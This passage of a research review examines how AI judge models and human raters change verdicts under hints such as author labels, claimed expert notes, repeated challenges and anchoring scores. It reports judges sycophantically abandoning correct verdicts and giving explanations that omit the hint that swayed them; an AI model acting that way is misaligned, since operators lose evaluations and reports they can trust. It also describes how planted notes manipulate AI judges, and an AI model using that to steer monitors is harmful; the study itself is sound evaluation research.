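The effect also varied widely around the average. Labelling the attacker "Me" lowered blame by about 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B, but by 3 in Mistral-7B and 2 in GPT-4.1-mini. Three of the four judges are small open models, so the result may not carry over to the larger models that operators now use. There is also no correct blame score to check the verdicts against. The attacking editor may have faced worse provocation earlier, although the label "Me" is not evidence of that.

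### Challenging a verdict

Once a judge has answered, the operator can question the answer. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of responses, then challenged their verdicts by simply expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or arguing for one response. Without these challenges, the judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt and none after a neutral request to reconsider.

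In the main experiment, the challenge always favoured the response the judge had rejected. In a second, counterbalanced version, the researchers chose the favoured response without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported the verdict.

| Result | Challenge always opposes the verdict | Counterbalanced challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
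| Verdicts changed, claimed experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with people before the challenge | 67% | 63.7% |
| Agreement with people after claimed experts disagree | 48% | 60.5% |
| Fall in agreement | 19.8 points | 3.3 points |

Some of this decrease is an arithmetic result of counterbalancing. If judges changed their verdicts only when opposed, counterbalancing would roughly halve the rates, to about 25% for all challenges and 37% for claimed experts.

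The judges seem, however, to have reacted to being challenged at all, whichever response the challenger preferred. After counterbalanced challenges, they chose the favoured response 49.4% of the time, slightly less often than after a neutral request (51.3%). If the neutral request again changed almost nothing, these figures imply that the judges abandoned about 18% of the verdicts the challenge opposed and 21% of those it supported. Dutta and Moharir don't explain why opposition overturned 49% of verdicts in the first version and far fewer in the second. The 3.3-point fall is therefore not simply a corrected form of the 19.8-point fall. A dishonest operator would always oppose the unwanted verdict, so the first version is closer to deliberate steering, and the second to a routine second round.

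In the main experiment, 64% of the changes on pairs with human labels were harmful, meaning that a right verdict became wrong. Random changes would have been harmful 68% of the time, because 68% of the initial verdicts were right. The judges gave up 45% of their right verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones, so the challenges led to very little error correction beyond what random changes would have produced.

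*Jagged Judges* tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on safety, toxicity, political responses and detection of AI-written text. Every challenge opposed the judge's first verdict. The researchers counted a change on a five-point scale only if the score moved at least two places, or from the midpoint to either end.

| Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Five-point scores changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
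|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed agreement among three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Repetition and trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A challenge from a claimed expert had little more effect than a counterargument alone, whereas claimed experts had a large effect on the two GPT-4o judges. Both kinds of challenge included a prepared argument, so the credential itself may have added only about 2 points. The claim about three reviewers came with three arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether the number of reviewers or the number of arguments mattered.

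Averaged over the four scripted challenges, a single turn changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, but only 9% of Grok-4.1's and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's rate was barely above what repetition and trivial changes produced.

Two design choices raise the headline figures. The researchers mostly picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure. On an ordinary sample of safety items, ten turns of scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of two-way verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the harder sample. The paper also reports that an adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, but it counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. The table's figures of 54.5% and 44.5% better describe a single conversation.

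Of the verdict changes that followed scripted challenges, 56% to 63% were harmful, compared with 70% for the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment. However, changing verdicts at random would give the same result if the judges had started with about 60% of these difficult items right. Accuracy falls under either explanation. For example, if 20% of verdicts change and 60% of those changes are harmful, accuracy drops by 4 percentage points.

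Of the three, pressure after the verdict has the strongest evidence for an effect. In two separate studies, one on recent models, it changed verdicts at well above the repeat rate. The evidence on wording lacks a repeat control, and the evidence on consequences comes mainly from one benchmark and three older judges. However, most judge models never face pressure after the verdict, because they give one verdict and receive no reply.

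## How far human raters follow hints

Operators who distrust a judge model often ask people to check its verdicts. This helps only if hints sway people less than they sway the model. The evidence on how far people follow hints comes from paid annotators (who label items), participants in surveys and economic experiments, and professionals such as radiologists and auditors.

### Annotators who see a model's labels first

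For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 annotators online and collected more than 7,000 annotations. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in which New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". A label became the crowd's verdict on an excerpt if at least three of five annotators chose it.

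One group of annotators worked without help. Three others saw GPT-4's labels, shown as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI" or as highlighted options on the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions (range over the three formats) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
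| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions raised the crowd's agreement with GPT-4 by 41 to 47 percentage points under the usual majority rule. Telling raters the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the suggestions on the form produced the most unanimous verdicts.

A majority vote can make people look more suggestible than they are individually. If each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, a majority will choose it 41% of the time. If a hint raises each annotator's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. A 25-point shift in individual choices becomes a 43-point shift in the majority verdict.

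The extra labels changed what the conversations seemed to show. Without suggestions, the crowd found only 4 excerpts in which speakers had based their health decisions on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, the crowd found 19, and this motive rose from last among three personal motives to a tie for second.

Annotators who saw suggestions for the New York excerpts reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, but they also had to rate the suggestions. Annotators answered about 12% of simple comprehension checks incorrectly, with no significant difference between groups, so they were probably reading the excerpts and not just accepting whatever they saw.

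The suggestions also inflated GPT-4's apparent accuracy. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. The score of a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. An operator who evaluates a model against labels that people made after seeing its suggestions is partly scoring the model against its own answers.

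That makes the score invalid, but not every changed label is necessarily a mistake. Agreement among unaided annotators was only low or moderate, and someone with 20 labels to consider can easily overlook one that applies, so some of the suggestions may have been useful reminders. Schroeder and colleagues did not check the labels against an expert answer key, which could have separated reminders from errors.

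In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with known answers. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the figures. The first three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

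The accuracy of the first three figures had no measurable effect on how people handled the other seven. They may have judged each table separately, as Beck and colleagues suggest. They may also have missed the pattern, because they had to notice the early errors for themselves.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect.

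Effort also influenced the verdicts. When participants had to correct each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer. They let more errors through but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy barely changed. An operator who asks raters to justify disagreeing, but not agreeing, creates a similar incentive.

This experiment can't measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, because no group worked without suggestions. Some of the mistakes were probably due to a lack of knowledge, since people caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the reporting rules. On one table, the AI's figure was correct under a technical rule, but only 21% of people accepted it. Deference to the AI can't explain why the other 79% were wrong.

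### Participants who know what the researcher wants

A suggested label may contain information about the item. Researchers therefore need a hint without such information to test whether people also change their answers just to please whoever set the task. Experiments on demand effects use such hints. A demand effect occurs when participants guess what result the researcher wants and change their behaviour to help produce it.

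De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, created demand effects to measure them. About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments covering 11 standard tasks from economics. A weak request told participants that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would. A strong request told participants that they would do the researchers a favor by giving, investing or working more than they normally would. Other participants received the same requests with "less" in place of "more".

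The table gives average results for three of the tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Weak request: less | Weak request: more | Strong request: less | Strong request: more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a dollar given to another participant | 32 | 38 | 25 | 43 |
| Share of a dollar put into a risky investment | 47 | 52 | 37 | 55 |
| Reported result in a game that tempts people to lie | 53 | 54 | 51 | 61 |

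Across the 11 tasks, the gap between people asked for more and people asked for less averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak request and about 0.6 with the strong one. Both figures compare opposite requests, so a request in one direction has roughly half that effect on average. The lying game is the task closest to a rater's work, because participants had to report a fact. A stated expectation hardly changed their reports, but a request for a favour did.

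In a separate experiment, 999 people did a task twice, first without a request and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved the other way, so the effect was not limited to a few unusually compliant people.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found almost no such movement. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, people chose between news articles from named outlets. Some learned that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others learned the opposite expectation. Neither statement reliably changed how much the outlet influenced people's choices.

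Mummolo and Peterson also offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, the bonus raised the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about military force and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among respondents from a commercial survey company.

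These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the shift in responses that de Quidt and colleagues found came from asking participants for a favour, which Mummolo and Peterson never did. Both teams told participants what they expected, which had a small effect in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments and no detectable effect in Mummolo and Peterson's.

The two teams also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues measured how much people gave, invested or worked, so participants only had to do as the researchers asked. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether a hint widened the gap between answers to two versions of a question. Suppose 50% of people support a group's right to hold a rally after reading one article, and 60% do after reading another. If a hint raises both figures by 5 points, the gap is still 10 points and the experiment records no demand effect. To help the researcher,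 respondents often had to work out which answer was expected from people who saw their version, without seeing the other version.

A test of this kind is also less precise, because with the same total number of people in equal groups, a difference between two differences has twice the standard error of a simple difference. Mummolo and Peterson's first survey had 1,395 respondents and three levels of information about the hypothesis. If the groups were equal, each comparison of two levels used about 930 people and had a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations. That is about the size of the average effect of de Quidt and colleagues' weak requests, so a single comparison could easily have missed such an effect. The largest survey, with 5,550 respondents, was about twice as precise.

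Roughly half of respondents also missed the hypothesis when the first two surveys stated it outright. About a third could pick it from a list without having seen it, and stating it raised that share by only 10 to 22 points. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays Sood's objection that this inattention may explain the null result. De Quidt and colleagues found some support for this in a representative panel where about 65% of people failed an attention check. Those who passed responded more to the requests. Raters who read instructions carefully may therefore be more open to such hints than distracted ones.

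Later work mostly supports the view that a researcher's wishes have little effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a null result from 2,254 participants who received explicit cues, some of whom had to divide money with another person. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that the potential impact is limited.

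Context that involves people's loyalties can still change how they describe plain facts. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama, a Democrat, or the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question named the party they opposed.

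Because people respond only weakly to researchers' wishes, a desire to please is unlikely to account for most of the 41- to 47-point shift in the annotation experiment. The annotators more likely treated GPT-4's labels as evidence, or used them to settle close calls.

### Fingerprint examiners who know about the case

Professionals have more knowledge than online workers, and more to lose from a mistake. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts. Each compared a crime-scene mark with a suspect's print, unaware that they had declared the same pair a match about five years earlier. They were told, falsely, that the prints came from the case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three experts declared a definite non-match, one could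 not decide and one still found a match.

Four of five experts changing their verdicts is a large effect, but the sample is tiny, and the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 96%. The experiment also had no control in which experts judged the same pair again without a hint. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery et al., 2012) offers a rough substitute. It retested 72 examiners after about seven months, and they repeated 89% of their identifications. If each of the five experts had an 11% chance of changing a verdict, the probability that at least four would change is below 0.1%. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless the five pairs were unusually difficult.

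The hint was also unusually strong, because it amounted to saying that the prints were a known false match. Dror and Charlton (2006) used more ordinary case information in *Why Experts Make Errors*. They gave each of six experts eight pairs of prints from that expert's own past cases. The experts changed 4 of 24 earlier verdicts when given a remark, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime, and 2 of 24 without one. The difference is about 8 percentage points, but it comes from only two verdicts and could easily be due to chance.

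Hall and Player (2008) tested a larger group of seventy examiners in *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?* Each examiner assessed the same mark, with a report describing either a forgery or a murder. The two groups' conclusions did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about emotional details, but it is weaker evidence about hints that indicate whether two prints match, because a murder report doesn't indicate that.

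The evidence on fingerprints shows that a very strong hint can overturn an experienced examiner's verdict, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in everyday casework. Even so, the risk has led some forensic scientists to recommend sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive case information in stages.

### Radiologists who see a wrong AI result

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) directly compared radiologists with different levels of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

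| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right. That group had only five people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

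The differences in the table compare readings with wrong suggestions to readings with correct ones, not to unaided readings. They therefore combine the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones, so they are not harmful flip rates. The run of correct suggestions at the start may also have built trust, although early accuracy made no difference to Beck and colleagues' participants.

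In *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do About It?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked without AI results in the first session and with them in the later ones. The researchers had made 12 of the AI results wrong. The table shows two of the later sessions.

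| Session | Patients wrongly cleared | Patients wrongly sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong AI result, which radiologists believed would be discarded | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong AI result, which radiologists believed would be kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |

When the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay on file, the share of correct decisions fell from 97.3% to 67.0% for patients who needed a scan and from 48.6% to 14.0% for those who did not. Wrong AI results therefore overturned at least 31% of the correct decisions in the first group and 71% in the second, where the radiologists had been much less accurate to begin with. Brown and colleagues' false expert note overturned between 11% and 38% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge model.

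These figures do not show that radiologists are more suggestible than models. The first group had only 4 patients and the second had 8, and the unaided session always came first. The AI was also right about the other 78 X-rays, so the radiologists had good reason to trust it, whereas Brown and colleagues' note always contradicted the judge.

### Auditors and an audience with known views

Wilks (2002) studied the timing of hints in *Predecisional Distortion of Evidence as a Consequence of Real-Time Audit Review*. Practising auditors assessed whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the view of the partner in charge of the audit before weighing the evidence, and others only afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand interpreted the evidence as more consistent with the partner's view.

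An auditor may reasonably give a partner's opinion some weight in the final judgement, but an auditor who also lets it influence how they read each piece of evidence counts that opinion twice.

The auditors' professional training did not prevent this distortion, but deference may not fully explain it. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, found that auditors also interpret new evidence in favour of whichever option is already ahead, even with no superior involved. A partner's view may work partly by giving one option an early lead. Wilks's experiment had no correct answer to check the auditors' conclusions against, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many errors it caused.

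*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who expect to justify a judgement to someone else, as an auditor does to a partner. They tend to move towards that person's views when they know them. Otherwise, they are more likely to consider several sides and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning.

Accountability has this benefit only if people learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and is interested in how they reached their judgement. People who learn that they are accountable only after committing to an opinion tend to defend what they have already said.

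In Tetlock's *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), participants gave their opinions on issues such as capital punishment, and some expected to explain themselves to a liberal, a conservative or a person of unknown views. Those who knew their audience's views shifted their stated opinions towards them, while those expecting a person of unknown views reasoned in more complex ways.

Paid raters are often accountable in the first way. When an operator displays an expected label and then approves or rejects the rater's work, the rater knows what the most important audience thinks. Online workers have good reason to care about approval. De Quidt and colleagues, for example, admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings above 95%. The radiologists' results also fit this pattern, because an AI result kept on file would let others see that a radiologist had disagreed with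 it. However, whether the result was kept or discarded mattered much less than whether it was shown at all.

### Why obedience experiments do not measure verdicts

The best-known experiments on authority measured obedience, so they don't show how far hints shift verdicts. In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter ordered 40 men to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 continued to the highest level. Many of the men protested or showed great distress while they continued, which suggests that the orders changed what they did without convincing them that it was right. A rater might similarly enter "unsafe" because a supervisor insists on it while still believing the item is safe. Milgram did not ask the men to judge the same material with and without an order, and the task had no verdict to compare with an answer key.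 His result therefore can't show how often raters enter verdicts they don't believe, or how often a supervisor's remark changes their beliefs.

### Which human results can be compared with results for models

The best comparisons use the same items and hints for people and models. Only two experiments in the table do this, and their results differ. Models shifted more than people in Haverals and Martin's experiment, while only people shifted clearly in Nahar and colleagues'. The other experiments allow a rough comparison only if they include a baseline without the hint and collect verdicts similar to those that judge models give.

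| Experiment | People | Hint | Effect | Can it be compared with model results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | 556 members of the public | Correct or reversed author labels | 13.7-point difference in choices | Yes, models did the same task |
| Nahar and colleagues | 505 members of the public | "Written by human" | Flawed comments scored 3.35 instead of 2.40 out of 5 | Yes, models did the same task |
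| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 paid annotators | A model's suggested labels | 41 to 47 points more agreement with the model | Roughly, but the verdicts are majority votes without an answer key |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | AI figures, some of them wrong | Unknown | No, nobody worked without suggestions |
| De Quidt and colleagues | About 19,000 participants | The researcher's expectation, or a request for a favour | 0.13 or 0.6 standard deviations between opposite requests | No, most tasks measured personal choices or effort |
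| Mummolo and Peterson | Over 12,000 respondents | The researcher's hypothesis | None detected without payment | No, they measured changes in another effect |
| Roush and Sood | Two online samples | The name of the opposing party | Ratings 5 to 10 points lower out of 100 | Only if models rate the same figures |
| Dror, Charlton and Péron | 5 fingerprint experts | A claim that the prints were a known false match | 4 of 5 verdicts changed | Roughly, but the sample is too small for a rate |
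| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Correct or wrong AI categories | 37 to 60 points lower accuracy with wrong categories | Only with tests that also compare correct and wrong hints |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 6 radiologists | Wrong AI results | At least 31% or 71% of correct decisions overturned | Roughly, with harmful flip rates, but on only 12 patients |
| Wilks | Practising auditors | A partner's view before the evidence | Evidence read as closer to the partner's view | Direction only |
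| Milgram | 40 men | Orders to continue | 26 obeyed to the end | No, it measured actions |

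## Why judges defer and whether their explanations say so

The size of a verdict shift does not reveal its cause. A judge may treat a hint as evidence about the item, as Bayes' rule allows. It may favour the verdict that seems likely to please whoever set the task. It may anchor, meaning that its estimate moves towards a value it has seen, even an uninformative one. A language model may also have learned in training to prioritise the system prompt over everything else it reads.

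Why a judge defers matters to an operator. A judge that treats hints as evidence should stop following a source once it learns the source is unreliable, but a judge that anchors on hints will keep following it.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Explanation | A note names a source but asserts nothing | The prompt says the source is unreliable | The note moves out of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
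| Evidence about the item | No effect | Little effect | Same effect, if the source is as credible there |
| Pleasing the operator | No effect, unless the note reveals what the operator wants | Full effect, if the operator still seems to want that verdict | Same effect, if the operator still seems to be the author |
| Anchoring | No effect, because there is no value to anchor on | Full effect | Strongest when the note comes first |
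| Priority of the system prompt | No effect, because there is nothing to follow | Full effect | Weaker effect |

In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a note that asserted nothing had no more effect than a placebo. This result is consistent with all four explanations, so it mainly rules out the idea that any mention of an expert unsettles a judge.

Testing judges with hints from an unreliable source is more informative. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, which suggests that they partly treat hints as evidence. But those models were answering questions, not judging someone else's work. Kapetanovic and colleagues never told their judges that the old scores were random. A direct test would be to tell judges that a coin toss had decided the earlier verdict, so that any remaining shift could not be an inference about the item.

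Brown and colleagues' other results also fit the explanation that judges treat hints as evidence. Experts persuaded their judge more than machines did, and confident claims persuaded it more than hedged ones. A plain statement that the errors were present had more effect than an order to treat the run as having them, which is hard to explain as obedience.

The judges gave the hints too much weight, however. In most of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge had found the right answer and then deferred to the note. Authority may not be the only cause, because judges also override their own evidence when there is no hint. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that gave one-sided verdicts where their instructions allowed a neutral one. When these judges had to list the evidence on both sides first, they had usually written down the opposing evidence before overriding it.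 Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

### What training on human approval does

Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. A reward model learns to predict those choices, usually by giving each reply a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

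Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The reward model then scores that reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.20/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, and a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the optimum.

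This explains how a model could come to agree with its users, but a judge that reads a note about a third party's verdict is in a different situation. Telling a judge about consequences is a cleaner test, because they contain no evidence about the item. However, Gupta and colleagues found only small shifts, which may have come from the urgent wording around the consequences. The GPT-4o judges that Dutta and Moharir challenged did not seem inclined to agree with the challenger either, since they abandoned verdicts about as often when the challenger agreed with them as when the challenger disagreed.

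### How developers rank an operator's text

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to treat an operator's messages like those from a relatively but not unconditionally trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator doesn't state one. It should treat instructions inside documents or tool results as information, not as orders.

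The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, set out a similar chain of command. OpenAI's rules came first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs had no authority by default. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that intent.

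These rules do not require a judge to accept a note that an expert marked an item as failing, because the note is a claim rather than an instruction. But a model that has learned to act on an operator's unstated reasons could take the note as a sign of the verdict the operator wants.

Brown and colleagues found that notes had about twice as much effect in the system prompt as inside the agent's log, which fits this account. However, the notes in the log were formatted as the agent's own messages, so they may have had less effect only because they were less credible.

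Other findings don't fit the explanation that judges defer to the operator's authority. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested largely ignored new safety policies, even though these were explicit instructions from the operator. Models also follow text that has no authority. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites an experiment in which agents adopted corrupted tool outputs more than a third of the time for every tool tested and rarely warned users of the conflict.

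### Anchoring on an old score

Kapetanovic and colleagues recount the classic anchoring experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 answered 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 answered 45%. A 55-point difference in the anchor raised the average estimate by 20 points, or 0.36 points for each point of difference.

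GPT-4.1 behaved similarly on one summary, where its score shifted by 0.27 points for each point of difference in the old score, but on a creative-writing text the value of the old score hardly mattered. When the researchers repeated the creative-writing test on three Llama models, only the smallest lowered its score noticeably, by 0.12 points, and the value of the old score again made little difference.

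Anchoring also does not easily explain Brown and colleagues' results. A note in the final message, after all the evidence in the log, had nearly as much effect as one in the system prompt, so a note does not need to come first to have an effect.

The evidence best supports the view that judges treat hints as information but give them far too much weight, and that in some cases they also anchor on numbers. Approval training and operator authority plausibly contribute too, but these experiments do not isolate their effects.

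### Looking for bias inside the judge

Another approach is to examine what a hint changes inside the model. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made seven kinds of surface change, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Judges scored every version from 1 to 10. Most of the changes were short notes inside the answer, so they altered the item being judged and were not strictly hints. But an operator could easily supply the same sentences as context.

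Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average score of 5.84. A note that only a small minority of earlier reviewers had approved of the answer lowered the average to 4.28, but a note that they had overwhelmingly approved also lowered it, to 5.38. None of the four explanations predicts the second drop. The judge may have penalised answers for self-promotion, although a note that the answer had been carefully revised raised the average to 6.61.

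A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the judge gave its score, with and without each change. They used pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points to estimate a direction, v, in which the change moved the activations. They then altered the activations h at one layer directly:

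h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the direction can drive biased scoring, adding it to a plain answer should lower the score, and subtracting it from an altered answer should restore the score. The table gives results for three kinds of unfavourable note in Llama 3.1 8B. Shifts are distances between the score distributions, in points.

| Unfavourable note | Shift from adding its direction | Average shift from adding a random direction of the same length | Share of the bias removed by subtracting its direction |
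|---|---|---|---|
| Few reviewers approved | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Claims lack citations | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

Random directions had a much smaller effect than the matching one, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the model. Swapping in the direction for a different kind of note had less than half the effect of the matching one, but several times the effect of a random one. The different kinds of note therefore seem to work through partly shared and partly separate changes in the model.

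Xu and colleagues state that steering along the direction is enough to change scores, but that notes may not normally act through it. Steering was meant to reproduce the bias caused by the note about few approving reviewers, but it shifted scores by 3.43 points, while the note lowered them by only 1.56 on average. Steering also reordered the answers, and the new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with the originals. The researchers could examine activations in only three mid-sized open models, and the main steering results come from one.

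The experiment cannot show which explanation for deference is correct either, because a judge that had reasonably lowered its opinion of an answer would also have an internal state that led to a lower score.

Xu and colleagues argue that the lower scores were unreasonable because graduate students rated the answers with and without notes as equally good. But the students compared the two versions directly, and for most of these notes they could see that the answers were otherwise identical. Their ratings don't show how they would have scored an answer if they had seen only the version with the note.

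### How often explanations mention the hint

An operator who cannot inspect a model's activations may look for a hint's influence in the model's explanations. The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that mention the hint. In the first label experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, this rate was zero for both judges under every label. The explanations instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

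The larger follow-up by Marioriyad and colleagues found more variation. These are the rates for factual answers.

| Judge | Source | Date | Author's education | Author's ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5% | 46% | 58% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 57% | 76% | 46% |

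On short stories, no rate was above 13%, even though the labels generally shifted verdicts more.

A candid judge would not need to mention the label every time, because many of its verdicts would have been the same without it. But the verdict shift gives a minimum for how many verdicts the labels changed. Swapping the date labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points across 100 pairs of factual answers, so at least 30 pairs received different verdicts under the two labellings. In each of those pairs, at least one verdict differs from what GPT-4o would have chosen without labels. The labels so changed at least 30 of its 200 verdicts, or 15%, yet none of its explanations mentioned a date. For Claude 3 Haiku judging stories, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 36%, and its acknowledgement rate was also zero.

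How often a judge mentions a label does not show how much the label affected its choices. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. When it judged stories, education labels shifted its choices by 74 points, but it mentioned them in only 13% of its explanations.

The prompt may have lowered the rates at which judges mentioned the hint, because it asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. That invites praise of the text and leaves little room for anything else. The omissions therefore show that such explanations are a poor way to detect influence, but not that the judges were hiding it.

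Longer records can reveal more of a judge's reasons. In Brown and colleagues' database example, the judge wrote that it was deferring to the expert. In another case, a script met the requirement to contain three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of commands). While checking it, the judge guessed that the earlier reviewer had objected to two of them as trivial. In its final explanation, as quoted in the paper, the judge wrote that the macros did not meet the spirit of the task, without mentioning the reviewer.

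Sometimes a judge influenced by a note gives an explanation that looks like ordinary strictness. In one case, an agent's research answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but did not link to it. The judge passed the answer in all three runs without a note, and in the quoted run it reasoned that the footnote implied the address. With a note that an expert had found the work incomplete, the judge failed the answer in all three runs, and the quoted explanation gave the missing link as a reason. Either verdict is defensible on its own, so the note's influence is visible only when the runs are compared.

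### Silent reasoning traces

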